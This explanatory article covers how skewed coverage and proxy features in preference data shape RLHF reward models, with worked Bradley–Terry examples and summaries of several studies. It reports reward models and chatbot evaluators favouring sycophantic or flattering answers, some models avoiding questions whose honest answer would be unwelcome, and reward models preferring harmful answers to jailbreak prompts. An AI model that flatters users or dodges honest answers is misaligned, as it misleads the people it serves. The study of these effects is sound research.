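# How skewed coverage in training data shapes the judgments of reward-trained AI systems

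## How reward training turns examples into verdicts

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training AI systems by reward. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the action turned out. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-reward actions more likely. Developers first used these methods mostly for games and control problems. A later variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes chatbots' answers and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

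A reward-trained AI system has to learn how good each kind of behaviour is from its training examples, because nobody specifies it directly. A chatbot, for example, finishes training with a high or low rating for refusing, for flattering and for correcting the user, each based on the examples in which that behaviour occurred. A *behaviour type* is a class of actions or answers that share a feature like these, an *encounter* is one training example in which the behaviour type occurs, and a *verdict* is the resulting rating. *Coverage* is how much of the range of behaviours and situations the training data contain, and in what amounts. Coverage has a *skew* when the frequency of something in the data is far out of proportion to how often it occurs, or how much it matters, in use. Skew can distort a verdict even when every example is correct, because of how training algorithms use each example.

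### Learning from reward directly

Mathematically, the system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, builds the basic training step from two factors: the direction to move the policy's parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and a number for how good that action was. A positive number makes the action more likely and a negative one less likely. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually receives in that situation. An answer with a reward of 0.6 therefore becomes less likely if answers to the same prompt usually receive 0.8.

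One common baseline is a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the total reward still to come from a given situation. The training program fits it to the rewards that followed, and the single prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of those rewards. If a situation came up ten times, with a reward of 1 in eight cases and 0 in two, the estimate moves towards 0.8. An estimate from only two encounters is also an average, but a far less reliable one. Actions the policy never tried do not contribute to the average.

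### Learning from comparisons

No program can compute the reward for much of what people want from a chatbot, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A *preference pair* consists of one prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. A user asks who the South African president is. One answer is simply "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

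Standard RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a *reward model* to many such pairs; it is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning against those scores, as a rule with a charge for moving away from its starting point. The link between labels and scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

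P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns their difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Since only differences enter the formula, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. Fitting the reward model means making the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises a *loss*, which for one pair is

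loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Suppose the reward model starts with a score of 1.0 for the Zuma answer and 0.5 for the Ramaphosa answer, which the annotator chose. The difference d, chosen minus rejected, is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability σ(d) of only 38%, and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss determines how much the scores change. Each training step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, the step size times 1 − σ(d). Here 1 − σ(d) is 0.62, so a step size of 0.5 moves each score by 0.31. The Ramaphosa answer now scores 0.81 and the Zuma answer 0.69, which matches the annotator's ranking, and the probability of the annotator's choice has risen to 53%. Another step on the same pair would be smaller. Once the difference reaches 3, each step changes the scores by less than a tenth as much as the first did.

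That calculation let the two scores move freely. In a real reward model, the step changes parameters that all answers share, so raising the score of the Ramaphosa answer also raises the scores of other answers that the network represents in a similar way. Ideally these are other correct answers, but they may also include longer answers or answers that end with a caveat. The label does not record which feature it was given for. Because the parameters are shared, a limited number of encounters becomes a verdict on a whole behaviour type.

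Pairs also differ in how much they change the reward model. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update from a single pair depends on the error term 1 − σ(d), described above, and on a second term that grows with the distance between the two answers in the network's internal representation. Two computer programs that differ in one fatal line are close together in that representation, so the pair produces a weak update even when the reward model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest average updates of any category. A type of behaviour can therefore appear in many pairs and still have little effect on the reward model, if the answers in those pairs differ only slightly.

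Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages. It uses no separate reward model. The policy itself supplies the score of an answer, in the form

s(A) = β × log(probability of A under the policy / probability of A under the starting model)

where β is a constant that the developer sets. This score goes into the same Bradley–Terry loss, and each training step then adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. As Lambert stresses, DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one. It has a peculiarity that bears on coverage. The loss rewards a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, and in practice the probability of both often falls, that of the rejected answer further. Some researchers suspect that the probability set free goes to answers that do not occur in the preference data at all. Lambert considers the practical effect poorly understood, but if the suspicion is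 right, behaviour with no encounters can become more likely without anyone having compared it with anything.

### Right labels and a wrong verdict

The loss for a whole dataset is the average of the losses of its pairs. One can sort the pairs by behaviour type and write the same average as

total loss = sum over types of (share of pairs × average loss within the type)

A type that makes up 90% of the pairs therefore has nine times the weight of one that makes up 10%, which the data collector may not have intended. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so a prompt with nine answers would have counted six times as much as one with four. OpenAI averaged over the pairs within each prompt to prevent this. The same arithmetic holds outside reward training. *Towards Balanced Behavior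 Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) proves that, for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations, giving every example in an imbalanced dataset equal weight biases the policy towards the frequent behaviours.

A larger weight isn't always harmful. If the reward model can distinguish common cases from rare ones and trains long enough, it can fit both, and their shares of the data hardly matter. The shares matter when one adjustment has to serve both kinds of case, or when training stops before the rare pairs have had much effect. Reward models usually do stop early. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, because further passes lead to overfitting.

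An invented example illustrates this compromise. A crude reward model registers only whether an answer agrees with the user or corrects the user. Its dataset has 100 pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer. In 90 pairs the user's claim is true, and the labellers rightly prefer agreement. In the other 10 the claim is false, and they rightly prefer the correction. The best fit is the score difference d at which σ(d) = 0.9, or about 2.2 points in favour of agreeing. If the model is then used where half of the users' claims are false, it still scores agreement 2.2 points higher every time, so it is wrong half the time even though every training label was right. If the dataset had contained 50 pairs of each kind, with the same labellers and standards, the difference would have been zero.

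A dataset with *label errors* can produce the same scores as the skewed one. In this example there are again 100 pairs, but all the users' claims are true, and the labellers mistakenly prefer a needless correction in 10 cases. The best fit again favours agreeing by 2.2 points, because this reward model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, so the loss is the same for both datasets. A careful second round of labelling would fix the label errors, but it would not help the skewed dataset, whose labels are already correct. A reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones would help there, if the data included enough false claims for it to learn from.

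### Where skew enters

Skew can enter a preference dataset through its prompts. Whether someone chooses them or users submit them, the prompts determine which situations a behaviour can occur in and how common each situation is. Imitation learning has a similar problem with driving data, which mostly cover ordinary road conditions and include very few pedestrians stepping out from behind an obstacle, although those moments matter most.

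Next, a language model usually writes the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the range of answers labellers can choose from. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their preferred answers to everyday chatbot prompts, and had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The people varied widely in the values they favoured, but the models' English answers kept almost entirely to secular values and values of self-expression. Labellers usually see at most four answers, and averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included at least one with traditional values. For the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", which Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, a religious labeller who would have liked an answer that draws on her faith might see four secular ones and pick the best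 of them. Her label accurately records her choice among those four, but the dataset contains nothing about her preference for a religious answer.

Even with a varied set of answers, developers must choose which ones to pair. The rejected answer may come from the same policy as the chosen one, an earlier version, a generator built to misbehave or a human writer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this choice determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion. Pairs like these contain many contrasts between strong and weak writing, but probably far fewer between two competent answers that differ in, say, candour. An answer's score also depends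 on which other answers it is compared with.

Skew can also come from the people who label the data. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on reward models for users with differing tastes, observes that the majority group usually dominates the training data, so a model trained on all of it tends to learn the majority's preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tests this directly, using a mixture in which one user preference supplied ten times as much data as the others. When the reward learned from this mixture carried most of the weight in training, the systems stayed safe on all tasks but earned high reward only on those that matched the dominant preference. The form of the question also matters. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a companion course that some labelling scales allow a tie while others force a choice, and that almost everyone then reduces the judgments to chosen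 and rejected, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

Skew among the labellers is harder to distinguish from label error. If most of them like flattery, a label favouring the flattering answer accurately reflects their taste. Whether it is an error depends on whether the developer wanted their taste or their considered judgment of quality, and the dataset doesn't show which.

### Where to read a verdict

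The most direct way to measure a verdict is to have the reward model score two answers that differ in the behaviour of interest, then compare the scores. Where training uses a value estimate, researchers can compare its predictions just before and just after the behaviour occurs. They can also observe what the trained policy chooses, or ask it to evaluate the behaviour.

These readings can disagree. Developers fit a reward model to predict which answer a labeller will prefer, and Lambert points out that accuracy at this task is not the same as the quality of the policy later trained on the model's scores. The policy also brings habits from its earlier training, so its choices reflect more than the reward. Research on the gap between what a system says and what it does borrows two terms from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a language model's *stated preferences* as the principles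 it gives in reply to general questions, and its *revealed preferences* as the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that several studies found large differences between the two.

The gap between a model's stated values and its choices is difficult to measure because the result depends on the method. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 language models, once by asking which of two values matters more and once from the models' choices in dilemmas. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which removed weak preferences from the stated ranking.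 When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some of the reported gap therefore comes from forcing models to choose when they have no firm preference.

Choices seem to be a safer guide when they have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, the same formula that turns human labels into a reward model's scores. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a task's score by 310 Elo points, enough to make it lose about six comparisons in seven with other features held equal. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the models themselves judged which questions had this feature and agreed only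 moderately. We also can't tell from the choices where a verdict came from. The same models tended to pick the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, although Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work.

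## How the mix of compared answers changes a reward model's ranking

A reward model gives each answer a single score that summarises every comparison the answer took part in. An answer wins more often against weak rivals than against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this, as do chess ratings, which use much the same formula and award few points for beating a weak player. The correction is complete only if a single score per answer can reproduce all the win rates between answers. When people disagree about what makes an answer good, often no set of scores can do this. The ranking then depends partly on which answers were in the training data and how often each appeared.

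### Scores follow average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what determines the ranking in such cases. They group the causes under the name *hidden context*: anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions the labeller followed. The result concerns an answer's *average win rate*,

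AWR(x) = average, over all answers y in the pool, of P(x preferred to y)

The pool is the set of answers from which the pairs are drawn, P is the share of all labellers' judgments that favour x, and a comparison of x with itself counts as one half. The theorem is that the fitted scores rank the answers exactly by average win rate. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores (regularisation), without which an answer that always won would get an infinite score.

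Voting theorists call this ranking the *Borda count*. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it. A candidate's total is proportional to its average win rate. Fitting one reward model to many people's labels therefore amounts to holding a Borda election among the answers, whether or not the developer intended it.

The reason lies in the training step, which raises an answer's score after a win and lowers it after a loss, by more the less the model expected the result. Across the whole dataset these pushes cancel when the answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into an equation that includes the penalty:

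AWR(x) = λ r(x) + fitted AWR(x)

The left side comes from the labels. On the right, r(x) is the fitted score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the fitted AWR is the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the pool. Each answer has one such equation, and only one set of scores solves them all. With a small λ, the scores reproduce every answer's average win rate almost exactly, but they can still be far off on an answer's win rate against a particular rival.

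An average win rate also doesn't measure how much a preference matters to the person who holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Suppose 80% of customers would rather read other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The grant information then wins only 20% of its comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the information would help the poorer students far more than it would bother the others.

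No algorithm can recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another from comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with two populations that produce identical data. For example, everyone in the first population might prefer answer B to answer A by 0.7 points, so A wins a third of the time. In the second, half the people prefer B by 6.9 points and the other half prefer A by 0.7. A again wins a third of the time, but the average preference for B is 3.1 points instead of 0.7.

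### The same labels, a different order

Suppose labellers compare blunt, hedged and flattering answers to users who ask for feedback on their work. Blunt answers beat hedged ones 55% of the time and flattering ones 60%. Hedged answers beat flattering ones 90% of the time. These figures can arise without careless labelling, for instance if 45% of labellers rank the answers, from best to worst, as blunt, hedged, flattering; 15% as hedged, blunt, flattering; 30% as hedged, flattering, blunt; and 10% as flattering, blunt, hedged.

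If flattering answers make up 10% of the pool and the other two kinds 45% each, the average win rate of a blunt answer is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.5325. A hedged answer averages 0.5175, so the reward model ranks blunt answers first. If flattering answers make up 40% of the pool and the others 30% each, the model ranks hedged answers first, with an average win rate of 0.645 against 0.555 for blunt answers.

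| Kind of answer | Average win rate, flattering at 10% | Average win rate, flattering at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.5325 | 0.555 |
| Hedged | 0.5175 | 0.645 |
| Flattering | 0.275 | 0.35 |

If f is the share of flattering answers, blunt answers lead hedged ones by 0.05 − 0.35f, which falls to zero when f is one seventh, or about 14%. Labellers' preferences don't change as f rises, and they still prefer the blunt answer to the hedged one 55% of the time. But hedged answers do very well against flattering ones, so they gain more than blunt answers do from each flattering answer added to the pool.

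Solving the equations with a negligible penalty puts blunt answers 0.06 points above hedged ones in the first pool and 0.40 points below them in the second. The second reward model therefore predicts that labellers will choose blunt over hedged answers 40% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. A developer who added many flattering answers as examples of what to avoid could unintentionally reverse the ranking of blunt and hedged answers, even though neither kind flatters.

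### When the mix does not matter

The mix of compared answers stops affecting the ranking if one Bradley–Terry model fits all the labellers and there are many comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a single labeller's choices follow the model. As comparisons of every pair accumulate, the fitted scores converge to that person's true rewards, and the mix affects only how quickly they do so. The three kinds of feedback do not fit a single model. Blunt answers beat hedged ones 55% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points, and hedged answers beat flattering ones 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. Blunt answers should then lead flattering ones by 2.4 points and beat them 92% of the time, but they actually beat them 60% of the time.

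Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove the converse in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. If the best Bradley–Terry fit misses the true win rate of even one pair, then some other mix of the same answers would give different score differences. The answers could still rank in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to each answer independently, the fitted order matches the order of the answers' average value to people. Ordinary inconsistency among labellers may fit this condition, but a split between people who want bluntness and people who dislike it does not.

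A second case concerns how developers build pairs of answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model suits a preference dataset. In a follow-up, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), they apply the analysis to a common method in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected answer. They assume one true ranking underlies all the judgments. If the rejected answer is drawn independently, the learned scores preserve the true order for any pool of answers.

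The distances between scores do depend on the pool. When no single answer makes up much of it, the formula that Pukdee and colleagues derive reduces to approximately

score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

where F is the share of the pool that the answer equals or beats. Take N = 4 and two answers, one better than 90% of the pool and the other better than 45%. Their scores differ by 3 × log 2, or about 2.1 points. If the developer changes the pool so that the weaker answer beats 80% of it and the stronger one still beats 90%, the difference shrinks to 0.35. Only answers that lie between the two in quality push their scores apart, so Pukdee and colleagues advise developers to fill the pool with answers that fall between those the reward model will most need to tell apart.

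A larger N widens these gaps, but it also concentrates the chosen answers at the top of the range, leaving fewer comparisons among middling ones. The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap. In practice, developers usually draw the rejected answer from the same N candidates as the chosen one. The exact result doesn't hold in that case, but the learned scores approach it as N grows.

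### Near-duplicate answers

In RLHF, labellers often disagree and the pool of answers they compare is often uneven, partly because language models tend to write many similar answers. Similar candidates can cause an equivalent problem in elections, and voting theorists call a voting rule *independent of clones* if entering copies of a candidate cannot change the outcome. The Borda count fails this test, and Procaccia and colleagues examined whether reward models fail it too.

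They first had to adapt the idea, since two answers are rarely identical word for word. They represent each answer as a vector of numbers, with similar answers close together, and assume that every labeller values close answers nearly equally. An algorithm is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any pool of answers and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two near-duplicates scores within δ of each other. The definition compares datasets whose win rates match the population's true ones, so sampling noise can't be the cause of any change.

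The standard regularised fit is not robust to duplicate answers, because adding a copy of one answer can change which answer ranks first. The proof needs only three answers and three groups of labellers, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and rank the answers differently. Answer A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The average win rates are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C, so A ranks first. Adding an exact copy of C adds another answer that usually beats A and usually loses to B. A's average falls to 0.51 and B's rises to 0.535, so B now ranks first. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but that does not help with paraphrases.

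Procaccia and colleagues then tried the same structure on real text. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write short replies to "Describe Paris", each focused on food, art or romance. The same model acted as the labellers. They instructed it that 40% of the labellers really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and had no interest in food. Another 30% ranked food first, romance second and art last, and the remaining 30% ranked art first, food second and romance last. They built two datasets, each with 1,000 comparisons between replies on randomly chosen topics. The second dataset's list of topics also included "restaurants", a near-duplicate of "food", which raised the share of food-related replies from about a third to about half.

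The researchers trained small neural networks on vector representations of the replies and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second, although the labellers' tastes were the same in both. Those tastes explain the direction of the change. Two of the three groups, making up 70% of the labellers, rank art above food, while only 40% of the labellers rank romance above food. More replies about food therefore raised art's score relative to romance's.

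As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose a *weighted fit*. It divides the space of all possible answers into regions by assigning each point to the nearest answer in the dataset, which produces a Voronoi diagram. An answer's weight is its region's share of the space, and each pair counts in the loss in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, answers at three corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer placed close to the third corner takes over most of that corner's region. The new answer gets a weight of 0.395 and the third corner drops to 0.025, while the other two corners change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

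The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted average win rate, and a theorem guarantees that it is robust to approximate clones. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for the three topics stayed about the same when "restaurants" was added to the list. However, the method requires someone to define the space of all possible answers. The researchers tried two definitions, a cube in the vector space and a region closer to the answers they had observed, and both gave stable scores.

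A stable ranking can still be wrong, though. The weighted fit replaces the dataset's accidental mix of answers with an even spread over the chosen space, so the ranking depends on that spread. If blunt, hedged and flattering answers each occupied a third of the space, the weighted fit would rank hedged answers first for every dataset, with an average win rate of 0.62 against 0.55 for blunt ones. An even spread may be a sensible default, but it won't necessarily match the mix of answers a chatbot will choose between in use.

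The evidence that clones cause problems in practice is also limited. The experiment covers one prompt, with simulated labellers whose tastes the researchers chose. Procaccia and colleagues say that it supports no conclusion about how common clones are, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably not divide so sharply by topic. Their theory assumes that every pair of answers is compared many times, but in real datasets a newly written answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest clustering similar answers and treating each cluster as a single alternative, but they leave open how the choice of clusters would affect the result.

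### Modelling pairs instead of scores

The ranking depends on the pool because a reward model compresses many win rates into one number per answer. Munos and colleagues avoid this step with a *pairwise preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern of preferences, the best prediction for a pair is its true win rate, no matter how often the pair occurs in the data, as long as it occurs. Such a model would predict 55%, 60% and 90% for the three kinds of feedback with either pool.

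Without scores, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half of the time. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither of two players can gain by changing strategy alone. In the feedback example, a policy that always gives blunt answers meets this goal whatever the share of flattering answers, because blunt answers win a majority against both alternatives. The weighted fit gives a different result with an even spread. Neither is simply the right answer, because the 90% win rate of hedged over flattering answers counts heavily in an average win rate but has no effect on the equilibrium.

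If no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is a mixture of answers. With the win rates from the clone proof, the equilibrium policy would give answer A about 42% of the time, B 15% and C 42%. Adding a copy of C would only split C's share between the two identical answers. With the standard fit, adding the copy would rank B first instead of A, even though B has the smallest share in the equilibrium.

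These advantages belong to the ideal case. Munos and colleagues note that with finite data or an imperfect model, the accuracy of predictions for a pair depends on how many similar pairs the data contains. A pairwise model that has seen few comparisons between blunt and flattering answers may still predict their win rate badly. It removes the pool's systematic effect on the order of well-covered answers, but errors from thin coverage remain. The paper's method keeps the policy near its starting point, partly because the preference model may be more accurate for answers like those it has seen.

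The experiments so far offer little evidence of a practical benefit. On a text summarisation task, the best of the new policies beat a standard RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons, with a large language model as the judge. Munos and colleagues caution that this does not prove the new approach is better. They had not tuned either method closely, and the two methods relied on different learned models, whose quality could explain the difference.

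### Scores from different kinds of data

So far, we have assumed that any two answers could be compared. In real preference data, labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. Since the loss depends only on score differences, the labels do not fix the overall level of scores for a prompt. That level depends on the penalty, if there is one, and on what the network carries over from other prompts through its shared parameters.

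In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much these levels can differ. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the helpfulness data, chosen answers scored −1.39 on average and rejected ones −2.26. In the harmlessness data, the averages were −4.15 and −5.23. Chosen answers therefore scored higher than rejected ones on average within each part, but the rejected answers in the helpfulness data scored almost two points higher than the chosen answers in the harmlessness data.

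Ouyang and colleagues call this *reward unfairness* and warn that a policy trained on such scores will become more helpful but less harmless. That should depend on how developers use the scores. If training subtracts a baseline for each prompt, a constant offset for that prompt cancels out. The offset matters when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones for further training, because most of the harmlessness examples would drop out. The low scores could also affect how answers to the same prompt are ranked if the network has linked them to a feature of the answers, such as refusing, instead of to the prompts. The averages alone cannot distinguish these cases, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that absolute scores from different domains are generally not comparable.

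Siththaranjan and colleagues found more direct evidence that combining the two kinds of data changes which answer a reward model prefers for a given prompt. They trained three reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, with one safe and one harmful answer to each. The model trained only on helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, the model trained only on harmlessness data did so in 4%, and the model trained on about equal amounts of both did so in 25%. Discarding the helpfulness data would not have been a solution, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The experiment used only an even split, so it does not show how quickly the preference for harmful answers changes with the proportions.

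To even out the scores, Ouyang and colleagues tried two changes to the loss. Both use a fairness measure that is highest when the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is the same for every pair. One version adds the measure to the training objective, and the other multiplies the objective by it. Afterwards, the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness data overlapped more, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 78.1% to 78.4% with the first version and 77.5% with the second. However, this accuracy is a poor measure of the original problem, because it depends only on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The fairness measure also uses only the gaps within pairs, so it does not constrain the general level of scores for a prompt. The closer overlap must therefore be an indirect effect of the network's shared parameters, and the method does not guarantee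 it for other data.

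## How accidental correlations in the data become general preferences

A preference label records which answer won, but not why. If winning answers also tend to be longer or contain bulleted lists, a reward model can predict the labels better by giving points for length or for lists. Length and lists are then *proxy features*, meaning they go with good answers in the training data without being what makes those answers good. The reward model keeps giving these points in conversations where a list makes the answer worse.

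The problem also occurs outside chatbots. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested reward learning on situations containing distractor features, which can correlate with the true reward but don't cause it. With distractors, the system learned the wrong reward, and training a policy on that reward took it much further from the situations in the preference data.

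### Which pairs teach a reward model about a feature

Suppose a simple reward model computes the score of an answer as

s = q + w × f

where q is its estimate of everything else about the answer, f is 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points a list is worth. Training sets w. Only score differences enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so w cancels out if both answers contain a list or neither does. The table sorts 1,000 invented pairs accordingly.

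| | Rejected answer has a list | Rejected answer has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has a list | 300 | 131 |
| Chosen answer has no list | 69 | 500 |

The estimate of w depends only on the 200 pairs in the top right and bottom left cells. The answer with the list won 131 of them, or 65.5%. If the reward model rates the answers in these pairs as equal in all other respects, the best-fitting w is the one at which the predicted win rate matches the actual one, as in the earlier example of agreeing and correcting answers. Here that means σ(w) = 0.655, so w is about 0.64. To bring w back to zero, the dataset would need another 62 pairs in which an answer without a list beat an answer with one.

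Real pairs also differ in other ways. Perhaps the answers with lists won because they covered the question more thoroughly. A reward model that measured thoroughness accurately could account for those wins through q and leave w near zero. But lists are much easier to detect than thoroughness or factual errors, so the model is likely to attribute some of the wins to the lists, especially if it trains on the data only once.

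*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an irrelevant feature gains weight in DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Chosen answers may have more of the feature on average. Differences in the feature may also correlate with differences in real quality, so that some of the weight that should go to quality goes to the feature. Both depend only on the source of the pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the reliance on the feature. The theory assumes that scores are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the list example, which simplifies how a real network works.

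The weight w also applies to every prompt. A large network could learn that lists help in recipes and hurt in letters of condolence, but it would need both recipe pairs and condolence pairs in which only one answer has a list. If the data contain no such condolence pairs, a general preference for lists fits the labels just as well as the narrower rule does.

### Five features in a real dataset

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such correlations in a widely used preference dataset and for their effects in the models trained on it. The study, which Bharadwaj and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, covers five features:

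- length
- structure, meaning lists or numbered points in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

The dataset was Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, the same rate as in the invented table. When only one answer used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

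To test the models, the researchers used *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one answer that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in a single feature. They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human judgments on each pair. They compared these judgments with the choices of four open reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) trained on Skywork and three chatbots acting as evaluators: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

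The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. They favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the change of sign matters more, because it means that when nothing else changed, people slightly disliked these features on average and the reward model favoured them.

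Jargon is the clearest example of an accidental correlation. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs that differed in jargon, but people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs. In the training data, jargon probably accompanied merits such as expertise. The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral but more than twice the human rate. Different people labelled the training data and judged the counterfactual pairs, so a difference in taste could explain part of the gap.

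The chatbots showed a different pattern, favouring the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. Nobody outside the companies can check these preferences against the chatbots' training data the way researchers can for the reward models using the Skywork sample.

Some of the measured disagreement comes from the human judgments. The reported agreement among annotators implies that, leaving out ties, all three agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. A two-to-one majority is weak evidence that a model chose wrongly. All three agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but those annotators were three of the researchers.

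### When people share the preference

The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of the tests, although structured answers had won only 65.5% of the relevant training pairs. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the models exaggerated the preference in the data. In the list example, a reward model with w = 0.64 correctly gives the answer with a list a 65.5% chance of winning. But when two answers differ only in the list, it always scores the one with the list higher, so a count of which answer scored higher would give 100%.

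A better test is to compare the reward models' choices with people's choices on the same pairs. People favoured the structured version as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of the pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. The reward models' preference for structured answers is therefore largely an accurate prediction of human preference.

A reward model can favour sycophantic answers about as often as people do and still make different choices on individual pairs. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. If a reward model and the annotators each independently picked the sycophantic answer half the time, they would disagree on 50% of pairs.

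Whether the preference for structure is a fault depends on the standard. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) holds that when two answers have the same content and differ only in format, an unbiased reward model should favour each about half the time. By that standard, a strong preference for lists is a bias even if people share it. A list can make an answer easier to read, so an even split seems too strict as a general rule. But people may also choose a well-formatted answer over a more accurate one, and a reward model that predicts their choices will do the same.

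### How few examples are enough

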